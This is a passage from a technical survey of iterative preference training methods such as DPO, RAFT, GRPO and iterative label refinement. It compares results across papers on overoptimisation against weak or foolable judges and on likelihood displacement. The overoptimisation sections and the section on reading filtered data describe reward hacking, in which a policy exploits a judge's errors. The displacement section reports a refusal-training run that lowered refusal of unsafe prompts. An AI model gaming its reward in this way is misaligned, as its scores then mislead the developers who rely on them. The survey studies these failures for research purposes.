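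They also tested RSO (rejection sampling optimisation), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Like the related method RS-DPO, RSO builds preference pairs from the model's own samples. It first fits a reward model to the existing comparisons. It then samples answers from the starting model and accepts each with probability $e^{-(R - r)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $R$ is the highest possible reward for that prompt. If the rewards are exact, the accepted answers follow the distribution that DPO is designed to learn. The reward model labels pairs of these answers, and DPO trains on them.

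RSO accepts too few answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 1 below the maximum has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. Xiong and colleagues therefore reduced $\beta$ in steps. They started with a large $\beta$, trained on the accepted answers, sampled from the resulting model and repeated the process with a smaller $\beta$. In this example, eleven steps would raise the acceptance rate at each step above a third. The multi-step version is a form of iterative DPO that needs no labels beyond the original 77,000.

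| Method | Labels from the gold model | Gold reward | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | None | 0.27 | – |
| DPO | 77,000, all in advance | 2.15 | – |
| RSO | 77,000, all in advance | 2.25 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000, all in advance | 2.59 | 63% |
| Three-round DPO | 25,000 in advance, 52,000 on new samples | 2.67 | 67% |

Three rounds beat one with the same number of labels, by 0.52 in gold reward and by 0.75 on prompts from a different dataset, even though the researchers favoured ordinary DPO by using the gold model to choose its best checkpoint. Longer answers explain at most some of the gain, since the average length was 263 after the third round, compared with 241 for DPO and 275 for RSO.

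The most informative row is multi-step RSO, which achieved over four-fifths of the improvement without the gold model labelling any new answers. Most of the gain from repetition in this experiment therefore came from fresh samples and a learned reward model rather than from fresh labels. The comparison does not control for compute, and both winning methods generated and trained on far more text than DPO did.

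### Why a fixed dataset gives less

This result is odd in theory, because a reward model fitted to a dataset cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. Using it to label new samples should therefore not beat training on the original pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) investigated the puzzle under tighter controls in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used single-turn HH-RLHF conversations, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model based on the larger Mistral-7B. Ordinary DPO and iterative DPO had the same 4,700 prompts and labelled pairs. In the iterative version, a separate reward model, built from the same starting checkpoint and fitted to those pairs, picked the best and worst of eight new answers to each prompt. Each of three rounds used a third of the prompts.

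Each score is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred replies. Ordinary DPO scored 63.3%. Iterative DPO scored 41.2% after its first round, 61.8% after its second and 72.7% after its third, so it overtook ordinary DPO only once it had used the same number of prompts.

Earlier work looked for the cause mainly in the samples. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues credited on-policy data, which let a model learn from its own answers and gradually correct its mistakes. Tang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations based on the data, the optimisation process, the loss and model size. Zhang and colleagues object that both groups overlooked the quality of the reward model. To separate its effect from that of the samples, they ran iterative DPO again, using the policy's own implicit reward instead of the separate reward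 model to choose the pairs. This scored 66.8%. New samples judged by the policy itself account for 3.5 of the 9.4 points gained through iteration, and the better judge accounts for the other 5.9.

Even the 3.5 points may not all come from freshness. The iterative runs trained on the best and worst of eight answers, which probably differ more than the two answers in an ordinary comparison. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, since ordinary DPO ran for only one pass through the data, and Xiong and colleagues had found in 2023 that two or three passes could give the best model.

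The separate reward model was the better judge because it is harder to overfit. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, it turns the network's final internal state into a score with a single layer of about 2,000 parameters, while DPO's preferences come through the token-prediction layer, which has about 103 million. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, and the separate reward model could not fit them at all. DPO is therefore also more likely to learn the accidental choices in real preference data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that judging can be simpler to learn than writing, and this experiment is consistent with that.

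If the judge provides most of the benefit, developers might get it without generating anything. Zhang and colleagues proposed to keep the fixed pairs but replace each label with a softer target:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat p + \alpha$$

Here $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the preferred answer is better, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps, so a near-tie changes the policy less than a clear win. This preference distillation scored 68.0% after 1.55 hours of training, compared with 0.92 hours for ordinary DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. It closed half the gap between the two. The researchers call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but the remaining 4.7 points are several times the sampling error on 2,500 test prompts.

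Soft targets also helped when combined with repetition, raising the three-round score from 72.7% to 74.3%. But the advantage of repetition depended on how accurate the labels were. When each label had a 30% chance of being flipped, iterative DPO still led ordinary DPO by 54.4% to 49.1%, but distillation beat both with 59.6%. At 45%, where the labels were barely better than random, ordinary DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell to 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three.

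### Expert iteration against iterative DPO

Two studies from 2025 compare methods in the bottom row of the grid, where both sides sample afresh. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 maths problems with an automatic answer checker. Each iteration took 1,024 problems and sampled four solutions to each. Their main interest was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO gives solution $i$ in a group the weight

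$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore raises the probability of solutions that did better than the group's average and lowers that of the others. RAFT trains on the correct solutions alone.

RAFT takes several gradient steps on each batch, so the later steps use samples from an older version of the model. To correct for this, the researchers also built a variant, RAFT++, which weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. RAFT++ stops raising a token's probability once that ratio passes a set limit. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three maths benchmarks.

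| Method | Trains on wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points on average, but nearly all of this comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where RAFT scored 40.8% and iterative DPO 31.2%. RAFT led by 1.4 points on one of the other two benchmarks and trailed by 0.7 on the other. The iterative DPO runs also used a different codebase and covered only one of the two models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that either loss is better over many rounds.

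The comparison of RAFT++ with GRPO is cleaner, because both ran in the same framework with the same number of samples. GRPO, which also trains on wrong solutions, scored 0.2 points higher on one model and 0.8 on the other. Reinforce, a simpler algorithm that gives every correct solution a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of −1, scored below RAFT++ on both models. The researchers traced much of this shortfall to problems on which all four solutions were wrong, where Reinforce makes every solution less likely. GRPO avoids this because it weights solutions by how they compare with the group average, so each solution in an all-wrong group gets a weight of zero. When the researchers made Reinforce skip problems with all-wrong or all-correct solutions, it scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO.

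RAFT learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations and then fell behind, which the researchers attribute to a loss of entropy, meaning that its samples became too alike. Its final deficit is still much smaller than the 8 points that Pang and colleagues gained on GSM8K from using wrong solutions. The two comparisons used different models and problems, but the main reason for the gap may be that they also used different numbers of rounds. After one round of SFT, a model still makes many of its old mistakes. Each new round filters those mistakes out of the next batch of targets, so repeated sampling can gradually provide part of the benefit that a contrastive loss provides at once.

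The other study, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers summaries and dialogue. It trained Qwen2-7B with feedback from a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, and used GPT-4-Turbo to judge each method's win rate against the starting model. It ran every method with three random seeds. Expert iteration here means SFT on the best of four answers, with new samples for every gradient step.

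| Method | TL;DR summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed human comparisons | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| Expert iteration | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |

On dialogue, expert iteration and DPO on fresh samples scored within two points of each other, and both beat DPO on a fixed dataset. Expert iteration scored 98.1% on summaries, but its summaries averaged 409 characters, about twice as long as those from DPO on fresh samples. He et al. treat this as overoptimisation.

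The methods also learned from different feedback. Fixed DPO used human comparisons, fresh DPO used the larger model's choices between two answers, and expert iteration used the larger model's scores for single answers. On existing human comparisons, the scores agreed with people 75% of the time for summaries and 74% for harmlessness, while the choices agreed 71% and 67% of the time. Expert iteration therefore had more accurate feedback than fresh DPO, which could easily explain its narrow lead on harmlessness.

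### Matching samples, labels and compute

The table groups the comparisons by grid cell. Scores are accuracies or win rates unless marked as rewards. The last column lists any differences other than the choice being tested.

| Cells compared | Source | Rounds | Scores | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers and DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | 1 and 1 | No clear gain over the starting model; 61% | None of note |
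| SFT on winners and DPO plus SFT | Pang and colleagues | 1 and 1 | 65.2%; 73.1% | None of note |
| One and two rounds of DPO plus SFT | Pang and colleagues | 1 and 2 | 74.8%; 78.0% | Probably the number of samples |
| DPO and iterative DPO | Xiong and colleagues (2023) | 1 and 3 | Rewards of 2.15 and 2.67 | Compute |
| DPO and iterative DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 1 and 3 | 63.3%; 72.7% | Compute, separate reward model |
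| Expert iteration and iterative DPO | Xiong and colleagues (2025) | Many and many | 52.3%; 48.8% | Codebase |
| Expert iteration and iterative DPO (helpfulness) | He and colleagues | Many and many | 88.3%; 89.8% | Type of feedback |
| Expert iteration and DPO (helpfulness) | He and colleagues | Many and 1 | 88.3%; 81.3% | Loss, source of feedback, compute |

Only the last row compares expert iteration directly with ordinary DPO, and it is the least controlled comparison. Results are more consistent in the rows that change one thing at a time. In those rows, a contrastive loss helps in a single round, provided that something keeps the model likely to produce the winning answers, and extra rounds of contrastive training help even when the number of labels or prompts is held equal.

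None of the comparisons between one round and several used equal compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterative DPO took nearly three times as long as ordinary DPO, and they did not test what ordinary DPO could do with the extra time, for instance with more passes or a larger model. Preference distillation gave half the benefit and took about two-thirds longer than ordinary DPO. The evidence favours repetition when the number of human labels is fixed, but these experiments don't show which approach is better when GPU hours are fixed.

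## Head-to-head results when the judge is weak or can be fooled

Further rounds of DPO helped when an answer key or a gold reward model scored the outputs. Most judges are less reliable. People overlook mistakes in difficult work, and reward models give high scores to some bad answers, which training then makes more common. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports the closest direct test of the two approaches under these conditions. In its experiments, further rounds of DPO made a model worse, while repeated SFT on a partly model-written dataset made it better.

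### Replacing the training answers

Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), starts with a dataset of human-written answers, some of them wrong. It uses comparisons to correct the dataset rather than to train the model directly. One round works as follows.

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Finetune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the other half.
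4. Ask the judge whether each new answer is better than the one in the dataset.
5. Replace the old answers that lost, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
6. Finetune the pretrained model from scratch on the updated dataset.

The split is there because a model tends to repeat the answers it was trained on, including their mistakes. On new prompts, a model finetuned on flawed answers is often more accurate than those answers, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

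ILR is closely related to expert iteration. It compares two answers, one of which is already in the training set, and trains only on the better one. Like STaR, it restarts from the pretrained model each round.

Ye and colleagues had to make the supervision unreliable artificially because they used tasks with known answers to measure accuracy. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions and had it write the "human" answers to the other half. The judge was another copy of the small model, trained to tell correct answers from ones that the small model had produced earlier in its training. A larger model then learned from the "human" answers and the judge. The mistakes in this supervision are systematic, like those of a person who misunderstands a type of problem, unlike the errors created by randomly flipping labels.

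The experiments covered four settings. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on the GSM8K maths problems and on a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests. Gemma 2B also supervised Llama 3 70B on writing database queries, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K.

The competing method was iterative DPO, with new samples from the current model in every round. The researchers trained only on the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident, because using all of them lowered accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%.

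ILR outperformed DPO in all four settings. The paper gives exact accuracies, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO on pairs of a new answer and a dataset answer | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| cDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

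The methods were within a point of each other after one round. DPO peaked then, so stopping at the right time would have given 35.9%, compared with 38.5% after three rounds of ILR. That 2.6-point difference is the most direct comparison in these experiments between repeated finetuning and a single round of preference optimisation. The gain is small, and ILR's accuracy slipped in the fourth round.

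DPO on pairs of a new answer and a dataset answer is the most informative control. It used the same kind of comparison as ILR but with a contrastive loss, and its performance still declined. But it kept training the same model, while ILR restarted each round, so either the loss or the restart could explain the difference. Two further controls would have separated these explanations: continued SFT on the winning answers, and DPO restarted from the SFT model on the pairs from all rounds. ILR also used more training compute per round than a single SFT run, because it finetunes two models on half the data each as well as the final model.

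ILR depended on its judge, even when the judge was poor. Performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced 15% of the answers in each round without any comparisons.

In another experiment from the same paper, paid workers under time pressure spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 answers to general instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Each method trained Llama 3 70B on this data for two rounds, with 1,000 comparisons per round. ILR improved in both rounds. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak KL penalty, and improved only slowly with a strong one. GPT-4o judged the final models. The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to such instructions, so ILR may have gained partly by replacing short answers with longer ones.

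### Too weak or too strong a penalty

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a dilemma in choosing $\beta$, the strength of its KL penalty. They varied $\beta$ on GSM8K and measured accuracy after four rounds. Smaller values worked better when the comparisons were based on an answer key. With the weak judge, small values left the model less accurate than it was after SFT, and only a narrow range of large values improved accuracy at all.

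A large $\beta$ limits the damage from bad comparisons, but it also prevents large improvements. The SFT model had learned many mistakes from its flawed training answers, and correcting them required a large change. ILR avoids this tradeoff by correcting the training answers and training a new model on them, without starting from the old model's weights.

This explanation fits the results, including DPO's success from the same flawed starting model when the comparisons used the answer key. It also suggests that ILR is unnecessary when both the original answers and the comparisons are reliable, because DPO then works well and the dataset needs little repair.

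### Overoptimisation laws

The decline in DPO's accuracy resembles the overoptimisation that OpenAI first plotted for summaries in 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it much more precisely. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

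Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

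The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the ideal case, repeated selection is equivalent to one round with a larger n, so expert iteration against a fixed reward model would follow the same curve, including its decline. Leaving the rejected answers out of the loss does not protect against a judge that scores worse answers higher.

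Random error in the judge can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any increase in the proxy score would then be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The measured curves do fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors break these assumptions or something other than noise is involved.

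DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

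How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit. The researchers tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the policy by proxy reward.

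The distance the policy can move on a fixed dataset grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of movement. Each additional ideal round of best-of-8 moves the policy about 2.1 nats and would therefore need roughly eight times as many comparisons. But the derivation assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Comparing the current policy's best answers breaks that assumption, so fresh comparisons could be more useful than the same number collected in advance.

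### Whether selection is gentler or just moves less

After a single round, the ILR model was further from the original SFT model in KL divergence than the DPO models were with $\beta$ at 0.03, 0.3 or 3, so small changes to the model don't explain why ILR seems safe.

But this doesn't show that selection is gentler at an equal distance either. Part of ILR's distance probably comes from retraining, since two training runs on similar data produce somewhat different models even when neither is better. Similarly, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward.

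In their comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning, best-of-n improved the answers faster per nat of KL divergence, but also overoptimised sooner. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

When Dong and colleagues increased the KL penalty in RAFT from 0 to 0.1, the model stayed closer to its starting point, but its reward fell from 2.14 to 2.03. Perplexity and the variety of the wording hardly changed. They did not measure human preferences across the different penalty settings, so the lower reward might reflect a loss of real quality or less exploitation of the reward model.

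None of these experiments compares the true quality of models trained by SFT on winners and by DPO at the same KL divergence and under the same flawed judge. The most likely explanation for ILR's stability is that at least 85% of its training targets stay the same in any round, and the rest are complete answers that a model wrote and a judge preferred. If the judge prefers a bad answer, that answer can enter the training data, but the mistake can't keep pushing the model away from a good answer.

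### What to carry from one round to the next

If a fixed judge eventually fails, developers can collect new comparisons and train a new one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how best to do this over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer from each pair, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model was trained on those choices. PPO then trained the policy against the proxy. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

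| Carried between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything was clearly best |
| Reward models | Newest only; average or lowest score; averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies |
| Starting policy | Newest; a point between an earlier start and the newest; original SFT model | The SFT model was most reliable |

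Keeping all the comparisons and restarting from the SFT model was the best combination. It narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward with each round, although the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. In the first round, the gold reward was below zero when the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances for every way of combining the comparisons.

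Keeping the comparisons from every round gave the fourth proxy four times as many as using only the newest. When the total was held constant, a sample from all rounds was only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. The amount of data therefore seems to have mattered more than its variety, as the logarithmic law would suggest.

Continuing from the newest policy worked worst. These policies overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from an interpolated policy gave steady improvement on average, but the most damaged runs still did not recover. With 160-million-parameter proxies, interpolation did better, and taking the average or lowest score of all the proxies performed nearly as well as keeping all the data.

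Wolf and colleagues used PPO, so these results apply only indirectly to expert iteration. They agree with ILR and with the small experiment on corrected summaries, where retraining on all the data also worked better. RAFT continues from the newest policy, the riskiest choice in this study, but its rounds of SFT on 2,048 answers probably change the model much less than 6,000 PPO steps do.

### Making the judge harder to fool

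Developers can also make a reward model more cautious without collecting new labels. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary reward model pick the best of 64 TL;DR summaries. They then trained it to score those picks lower relative to summaries from a reference policy, while still predicting the human comparisons. Lowering a score that the comparisons support makes those predictions worse, so only unsupported scores can fall freely.

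They tested both versions with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the results against human-written summaries:

| Method | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Best-of-128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

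DPO scored 38.8% on the same task. Best-of-64 scored well below that with the ordinary reward model and about the same with the pessimistic one, so its weakness came from the judge rather than from selection. Better selections should make better targets for expert iteration, but Xu and colleagues did not test this by finetuning a model on the selected summaries.

Too much caution can also hurt performance. With a KL penalty, PPO did worse on the pessimistic model than on the ordinary one, presumably because the two safeguards together constrained it too much. Without a penalty, PPO on the pessimistic model moved 114 nats from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, which is further evidence that distance alone does no harm.

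Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the judge during training instead. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts, whose time is scarce. A proxy judge based on the policy's own model did most of the scoring. The expert periodically wrote assessments of the current policy's answers, and the researchers used these to update the proxy. They measured each method's improvement as a fraction of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

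| Proxy judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | Up to 35% | Up to 35% |
| Finetuned on the expert's assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

Finetuning the proxy recovered the whole improvement with a third of the expert assessments for stories and a tenth for research plans. For stories, a twentieth of the assessments recovered 80% of the improvement. Updating the prompt needed even fewer assessments, but it brought little gain after the first update, and for research plans it did no better than never updating the proxy.

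The most important result for expert iteration comes from a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, as RAFT's does. The researchers trained it on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as their largest run on full assessments. Each refresh improved its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised again within 200 training steps. The proxies trained on written assessments lasted much longer. Fresh samples evidently aren't enough if the judge learns from scores without the reasons for them.

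Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They trained the policies with GRPO, so they did not test SFT on selected answers. They also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues and supports refreshing the judge before quality starts to fall.

### Reading the filtered data

Dong and colleagues also say RAFT has the advantage that developers can read the filtered dataset before the model trains on it. They claim this lets developers catch reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge's errors, but they did not test this by having people look for it in the data. They recommend inspecting the first filtered answers to choose a sampling temperature, because LLaMA-7B sometimes produced random symbols at high temperatures.

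The argument is sound but limited. In SFT, every answer whose probability the loss directly raises is in the dataset. DPO's pairs can also be read, but they are a poorer guide to the outcome, because lowering the probability of a rejected answer can raise the probability of answers that appear in no pair, such as the very long ones in Gui and colleagues' experiments.

A reader would probably notice the crudest failures. The 2019 summariser copied whole sentences, and an overoptimised policy from 2020 wrote nearly the same misspelt summary for post after post. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the stories suddenly grew much longer and switched languages. Some of these faults, such as repeated stock phrases, are obvious only across many answers.

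Rare faults are easier to miss. A full run of RAFT selected more than 20,000 answers. Someone who read 100 random answers from one round would almost certainly see a fault that affected 5% of that round's answers. The chance drops to about 63% for a fault in 1% of answers and to about 10% for a fault in 0.1%.

Reading more answers doesn't help a reader who can't recognise the mistakes, and a reader who can could have served as a better judge. In ILR's GSM8K experiment with the weak judge, the share of correct training answers rose from round to round but reached only about 40%, so the model was improving while most of its dataset was still wrong.

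The filtered data also leave out the rejected answers. If a reward model slightly favours confident answers, admissions of uncertainty gradually disappear from the training set, even though each remaining answer is fine on its own. To detect this, developers have to keep the rejected answers and compare them with the accepted ones, for instance by length, tone or refusal rate. This comparison would still miss traits that pass through filtering without any visible sign in the text.

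Comparing answers side by side can also make individual errors easier to see. In the study with hurried workers, one worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker saw this next to a model's correct explanation and chose the model's.

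## Stability within a run and over repeated rounds

Even with an accurate judge, finetuning can make the preferred answers less likely, make a model's answers too similar, or damage skills that the training data don't cover. When training is repeated, successive rounds can also keep reversing each other's changes. A model's score on the training task can rise while any of these problems gets worse, so each needs its own measurement.

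| Failure | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Within one run, the loss keeps falling but the answers get worse | Log-probability of the preferred answers; win rate against the starting model at successive checkpoints |
| Lost variety | Samples become too alike | Entropy; distinct word sequences; similarity of meaning; pass@k |
| Forgotten skills | Performance falls on tasks outside the training data | Benchmarks for other tasks, before and after training |
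| Oscillation | Successive rounds favour different answers and never settle | Variance of each answer's probability from round to round |

Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over a model's samples, and it is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. It rises little as k grows if a model keeps repeating one wrong approach.

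KL divergence from the reference policy is a poor substitute for measuring entropy directly. *ReCo* (2026) compared GRPO with a reweighted version meant to keep solutions varied, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. Entropy ended at 0.041 for GRPO and 0.164 for the reweighted version, although their KL values stayed on a similar scale.

### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

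DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −110 and the rejected answer's falls from −100 to −130, the loss decreases even though both answers have become less likely. Pang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on maths solutions with DPO alone.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the loss also falls. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases. To find out where it goes, they trained three models on single prompts with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and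 "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens' vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the score of a quite different token.

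In a toy example, each token's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector by 1 − 2 = −1, in units of the step size. The score of "Yes" rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" by 2. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The probability of "No" falls whenever "Yes" is more than half as likely as "Never".

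For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same analysis. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the text vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

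Their most worrying experiment used DPO solely to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two answers to each prompt from each model, ranked refusals above compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused often, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts.

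These pairs were on-policy when training began, so fresh sampling alone does not prevent displacement. Further rounds may even make it more likely, because a better model's two samples are more often similar, and similar pairs cause the most displacement.

### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies on the refusal task. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss, as Pang and colleagues had done, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. Training on human-labelled pairs from a varied set of other models also avoided displacement.

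Filtering discards most of the data, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use the similar pairs without applying DPO's loss to them. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. They report improvements over existing methods on five model families, including in length-adjusted win rates.

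Other work looks for the cause in the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", which is strongest when training pushes down an answer that the model already finds very unlikely. This helps explain why DPO often works better on on-policy pairs, whose rejected answers are seldom so unlikely. The paper proposes training on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses an optimiser that avoids directions in which the loss curves steeply, because its analysis finds that updates from rejected answers grow fastest there.

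In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to DPO's derivation, which assumes a KL penalty over all possible answers. They prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same loss. Let t be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability. The KL penalty depends on $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If an answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimum under the narrower penalty gives every answer in the dataset at most about 37% of its reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the probability doesn't change.

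They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with both losses, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries.

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but it barely improved on the starting model. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own loss. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. At least in this setting, a developer could have predicted the problem after one pass.

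### When each policy shapes the next round

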